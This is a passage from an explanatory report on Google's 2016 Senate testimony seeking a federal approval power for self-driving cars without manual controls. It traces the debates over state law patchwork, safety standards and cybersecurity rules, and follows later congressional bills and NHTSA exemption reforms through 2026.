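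Better software makes that job harder. Google's rate fell to 0.20 takeovers per 1,000 miles in 2016, and Waymo (2019) reported 0.09 for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. At that rate, a typical driver would have to intervene about once every ten months, and few people would still be watching. Together, the takeovers and the evidence of over-trust support having trained drivers, rather than customers, supervise the software until it can drive without supervision.

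### What regulators later allowed

In 2018 California stopped requiring a driver in self-driving cars. Its new rules let companies test the cars with nobody at the wheel and then offer them to the public, provided the cars met the federal standards or had an exemption.

Waymo built its driverless service on production cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals, so it did not have to wait for NHTSA to solve the problems in the 2016 letter. Waymo achieved its large reduction in injury crashes with those cars, which supports Urmson's case for removing the driver but also suggests that the controls are not the serious hazard he feared.

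NHTSA moved more slowly on manual controls. In 2026, Zoox still needed an exemption for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. Ten years earlier, NHTSA had suggested that Google seek one.

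## The request for national rules and a new federal power

An exemption would have limited Google to 2,500 cars a year, so Urmson asked the senators for a national approach in place of differing state laws, and a new power for the Secretary of Transportation to approve cars such as Google's. Other companies on the panel shared his worry about state laws. He did not explain how the government would judge whether a car was safe enough to approve. Congress has granted neither request. NHTSA has since made exemptions easier to get, but it still has no standard for how well a car must drive itself.

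### State laws and state lines

Urmson told the committee that 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years, and that five states had passed laws. He said those laws were all meant to help the technology but had no common definitions, licensing structures or expectations of manufacturers. If every state went its own way, he said, taking a self-driving car across state lines would be "an unworkable situation."

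Most of the 53 bills had not become law, so they indicated possible future state rules more than the rules companies already faced. A test car had also already crossed state lines with someone at the wheel. In April 2015, Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles through 15 states, from San Francisco to New York, with an engineer ready to take control. *Testimony of Glen W. De Vos* reports that the car did 99% of the driving.

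Differing state rules would be harder on a car with no driver. Government Technology wrote that if California adopted its draft rule requiring a licensed driver while Nevada allowed driverless cars, a car without a steering wheel could carry passengers around Reno but would have to stop at the California border.

Urmson was right that the patchwork of state laws was growing. Lyft's Joseph Okpaku counted nearly 60 new bills in more than 20 states in the first weeks of 2017, according to Route Fifty's *Auto Industry Is Wary of State and Local Government Automated Vehicle Laws* (2017). By that fall, 20 states and the District of Columbia had enacted laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017).

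The new approval power would probably not have solved this problem by itself, because a federal decision that a car is safe enough to sell does not settle whether a state may require a licensed driver inside it. Congress would also have needed to preempt California's requirement. Urmson called for "a unified approach" but did not say whether he wanted preemption.

### How the new power would work

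Urmson's written statement has only two sentences on how the power would work. He had already sent a fuller proposal to Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx, whose department had invited companies to suggest ways to get the technology onto public roads faster. *Google gives federal plan for self-driving car* (Pritchard, 2016) describes the plan based on a summary that the Associated Press obtained.

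Urmson sent the letter on Friday 11 March, four days before the hearing. Consumer Watchdog gives that date. Engadget (2016) wrote on Friday 18 March that he had sent it "on Friday," which could be taken to mean that day, but the Associated Press had already reported on the letter on 17 March.

| | Exemption | Google's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | A manufacturer that can establish one of four grounds | Any company making a car that drives itself without human intervention |
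| Safety test | On the most relevant ground, overall safety at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles | Safety that would "meet or exceed" the level the federal standards require |
| Number of cars | Usually 2,500 a year | No limit mentioned |
| Duration | Usually two years, renewable | No limit mentioned |
| Time for a decision | Several months to several years in practice | A "tight but realistic" time frame |
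| Conditions | Any terms the Secretary considers appropriate | Limits on use, based on safety concerns |
| Public involvement | Notice and comment | "Full public input" |

The law on exemptions already provided for conditions and public comment. The new power would have given Google a deadline for the government's decisions and, apparently, freedom from the limit on the number of exempt vehicles.

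According to Urmson's written statement, a car would have to be as safe as the federal standards require, even if it lacked some of the equipment they specify. Pritchard wrote that a company would have to show that its vehicles "passed federal safety standards." That cannot be literally right, because a car that passed them all could go on sale without special permission.

### The missing measure of safety

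Even this wording left a large gap, because the federal standards covered a car's equipment and not its driving. Read literally, it let a company pass Urmson's test by showing that its brakes and lights worked as well as ordinary ones, without showing that its software could handle a busy intersection.

Urmson probably meant more than that. He quoted NHTSA on the need for safety equal to or better than what "is now available," and Government Technology understood him to mean cars safer than the status quo. But this leaves unclear which existing cars a self-driving car should be compared with. De Vos cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found automatic braking, lane departure warnings and blind spot detection could cut deaths by 31% if every car had them. A self-driving car could therefore be safer than the average car on the road but less safe than a person driving a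 car with those features.

Google's plan, as the Associated Press described it, also did not specify what evidence would count. Google had driven far too few miles for road tests to be sufficient evidence. The government would have had to rely on simulations, track tests or the company's own records, and decide how far to trust them.

Cummings pointed to aviation as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration has a clear process for certifying aircraft software, and it does not let airliners land automatically until it has approved the test evidence. She argued that no one should certify self-driving cars until manufacturers disclosed how they tested them.

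Cummings generally favored letting states govern such matters, but she thought self-driving cars were complex enough that NHTSA should lead the testing. She also doubted that the agency could, because the government had not kept enough staff who understood such systems. Her doubt also applies to Urmson's proposal, since an agency short of experts would struggle to judge applications well on a tight deadline.

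### What the other companies wanted

De Vos came closest to Urmson's position. He called uniform rules for driverless cars in all 50 states "critical" and named as obstacles state laws that require a licensed driver in the car and federal rules on the position of dashboard controls. He asked Congress, the administration and the states for "flexibility" rather than a particular new power.

In *Testimony of Joseph Okpaku*, Lyft's Okpaku (2016) described the worst possible outcome as "an inconsistent and conflicting patchwork of local, municipal and county laws." He called for both restraint and consistency in regulation. Lyft had experience with differing laws, since the number of states with ride-hailing rules had risen from one to 30 in three years. The industry grew quickly over the same period, which suggests that companies can grow despite the burden of differing laws. But a ride-hailing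 company can adapt its procedures to each state more easily than a carmaker can add a steering wheel.

GM had the least in common with Google. In *Statement to U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation*, Ableson (2016) supported policies to speed up automation "through real-world projects" but mentioned neither conflicting state laws nor a new approval power. He expected the first highly automated cars to reach the public in controlled ride-sharing fleets, and thought this would encourage partnership with state and local governments. GM moved closer to Google's view within a year. Route Fifty reported that in February 2017 Ableson complained to Congress about varying state rules and asked it to let the Secretary grant specific exemptions for developing highly automated vehicles.

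Some senators were already sympathetic to the request. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told Carrier Management (2016) that uniform national rules were "absolutely critical" and that a patchwork of rules would not add to safety.

### Markey's yes-or-no question

The companies were more reluctant when senators asked about rules that would bind them. Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, both Democrats, had introduced a bill that would require NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission to set standards to protect drivers' privacy and prevent hacking. Markey asked each executive for a yes or no on whether such standards should be mandatory, and none said yes.

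Urmson replied that Google came under regular attack and had "hundreds of people devoted to cybersecurity," according to Hawkins's *Self-driving car makers deflect privacy and security questions in Congress*. He later said he could not comment for Google on uniform standards for the industry. On privacy, he said Google had "a variety of policies," Nextgov's *Driverless-Car Makers on Privacy* (2016) reported.

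Ableson preferred "a more flexible approach," and De Vos said Delphi had not taken a position. Okpaku said Lyft was developing its own privacy policies. He also supported "well thought out cybersecurity principles" that would be the same in every state, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why concerns about self-driving cars may require a more hands-on approach* (2016).

Nextgov reported that Markey told the witnesses others had made the same argument about airbags and seat belts three decades earlier, asking Congress to leave the matter to individual companies. Blumenthal warned that the technology's credibility could become "exceedingly fragile" without uniform, mandatory standards. Cummings was the only witness to agree that there should be minimum standards.

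The comparison with airbags is imperfect because a regulator can test every airbag in the same kind of crash for years, while hackers keep changing their methods. A detailed cybersecurity rule could soon be out of date. That is a reason to make the rule flexible, but a flexible rule can still be mandatory. The companies' answers also weakened their case for national rules, because they wanted Congress to replace conflicting state requirements but would not commit to a federal one.

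### Consumer groups defend the slower route

On 3 March, before Google sent its letter, four consumer groups and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, wrote to Foxx and NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, to ask for public meetings on self-driving cars. The groups were the Center for Auto Safety, Consumers Union, Consumer Watchdog, and Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety. Rosekind then announced two meetings for April, one in Washington and one in California.

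On the day of the hearing, Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson argued that federal regulators already had a process for writing safety rules. Congress "shouldn't skirt those rules just because tech industry giants like Google ask," he said. On 7 April the group wrote to ask Foxx and NHTSA to make Google answer ten questions within 30 days, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Consumer Watchdog* (2016). The first was whether Google would publish a complete list of the situations its cars could not yet understand.

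Consumer Watchdog described Google's plan as a way to "avoid compliance with the law." This was too harsh, since Google was openly asking Congress to change the law, and exemptions already let companies depart from the standards. The group's argument for rulemaking was stronger. When NHTSA writes a rule, it has to state publicly what every manufacturer must do. Under Google's plan, the agency would have judged each company's car separately, against an undefined test.

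A Republican spokesman said the committee was not working on legislation, according to Pritchard. Nelson's spokesman said the senator was open to giving regulators more authority if doing so did not compromise safety. Urmson had told the Democratic staff that legislation was being prepared, but he did not give them a draft.

### What Congress did

Fortune (2016) reported that in September 2016 NHTSA asked companies to voluntarily submit a 15-point safety assessment, and that Foxx said the agency would seek to make it mandatory. NHTSA also raised the idea of requiring federal approval before any highly automated car went on sale. That would have gone further than Urmson's proposal, which gave companies an additional route to market and left self-certification in place. A year later the Trump administration issued new guidance under which safety assessments were "not subject to federal approval."

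Congress came closest to acting in 2017. The House passed a bill, H.R. 3388, by voice vote on 6 September, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar one, S. 1885, on 4 October. The House bill did not create the approval power Urmson had requested. Instead, it expanded exemptions, eventually to 100,000 vehicles a year. The Congressional Research Service (2017) lists its other main provisions:

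- States could not regulate the design of self-driving cars unless their laws were identical to federal law.
- Each manufacturer would have to submit a certification showing how it was addressing safety.
- Manufacturers would have to develop cybersecurity and privacy plans and make them public.

This would have given the companies much of what they wanted on numbers and state laws, and it would have given Markey and Blumenthal a weaker version of what they wanted on hacking and privacy. But the full Senate never voted on its bill. Markey, Blumenthal and other Democrats objected that it would override state safety rules even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones to replace them. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

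The Senate committee took up the subject again on 4 February 2026. CBS News reported that about half the states had laws on self-driving cars by then, and that these laws still differed. Witnesses from Waymo and Tesla asked for a federal framework, much as Urmson had ten years earlier. The chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to include one in that year's surface transportation bill, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also favored strong federal rules, but not in that bill. She worried that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees in a year, a loss that made Cummings's earlier concern about staffing more pressing.

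The industry's request had become more specific by then. Jeff Farrah, the head of its trade association, proposed a national store of safety data and a requirement that each company produce a "safety case," a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles are safe. This would give regulators something to examine, which Google's proposal did not, but they would still have to decide how safe the vehicles must be. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, wanted companies to keep their safety cases up to date and opposed overriding state and local governments.

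New proposals before Congress in 2026 included H.R. 7390 and the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, but none had changed the 2,500-vehicle limit by the end of July.

### What NHTSA did without Congress

NHTSA has found that existing law lets it do part of what Google wanted. In April 2025 it extended its exemption program for research and demonstrations, which had covered only imported vehicles, to those built in the United States. Zoox received the first exemption for U.S.-built vehicles that August.

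NHTSA also promised faster decisions on commercial exemptions. Duffy conceded in NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process* that critics were right to complain about the process taking years. Under the new approach, a company can start with a small service under strict conditions, which NHTSA can loosen or tighten as the technology changes. This is close to the conditional approval Urmson had proposed. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the law already allowed exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate," but the agency had seldom set terms and had never adjusted them over time.

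In July 2026 NHTSA announced an interim rule that lets a commercial exemption cover vehicles built before the agency grants it. But the agency cannot remove the limits on the number of vehicles and the duration of the exemption, which are in the statute and apply to Zoox's exemption too.

The agency is also rewriting the standards themselves. It has proposed changes to the rules on brakes, gear shifting and windshield wipers, and plans others for controls, lighting, mirrors and stability control. Together, these changes cover all the main obstacles it identified for Google in 2016. Once it finishes, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary," according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The slow process that Consumer Watchdog defended may therefore remove the barrier that Google wanted to bypass.

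Until then, NHTSA expects companies to apply for exemptions. In September 2026 it was investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin, which Tesla had deployed without going through that process, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026).

Changing the equipment rules will not answer the question Urmson left open, because those rules do not measure how well a car drives. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for self-driving cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the agency is developing the standards partly in response to recent mishaps on the road.

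States can still decide whether the cars may operate. In California, a company needs state permits before it can carry passengers in driverless cars. Waymo needs them even though its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the approval power Urmson requested would probably have made no difference to this requirement.
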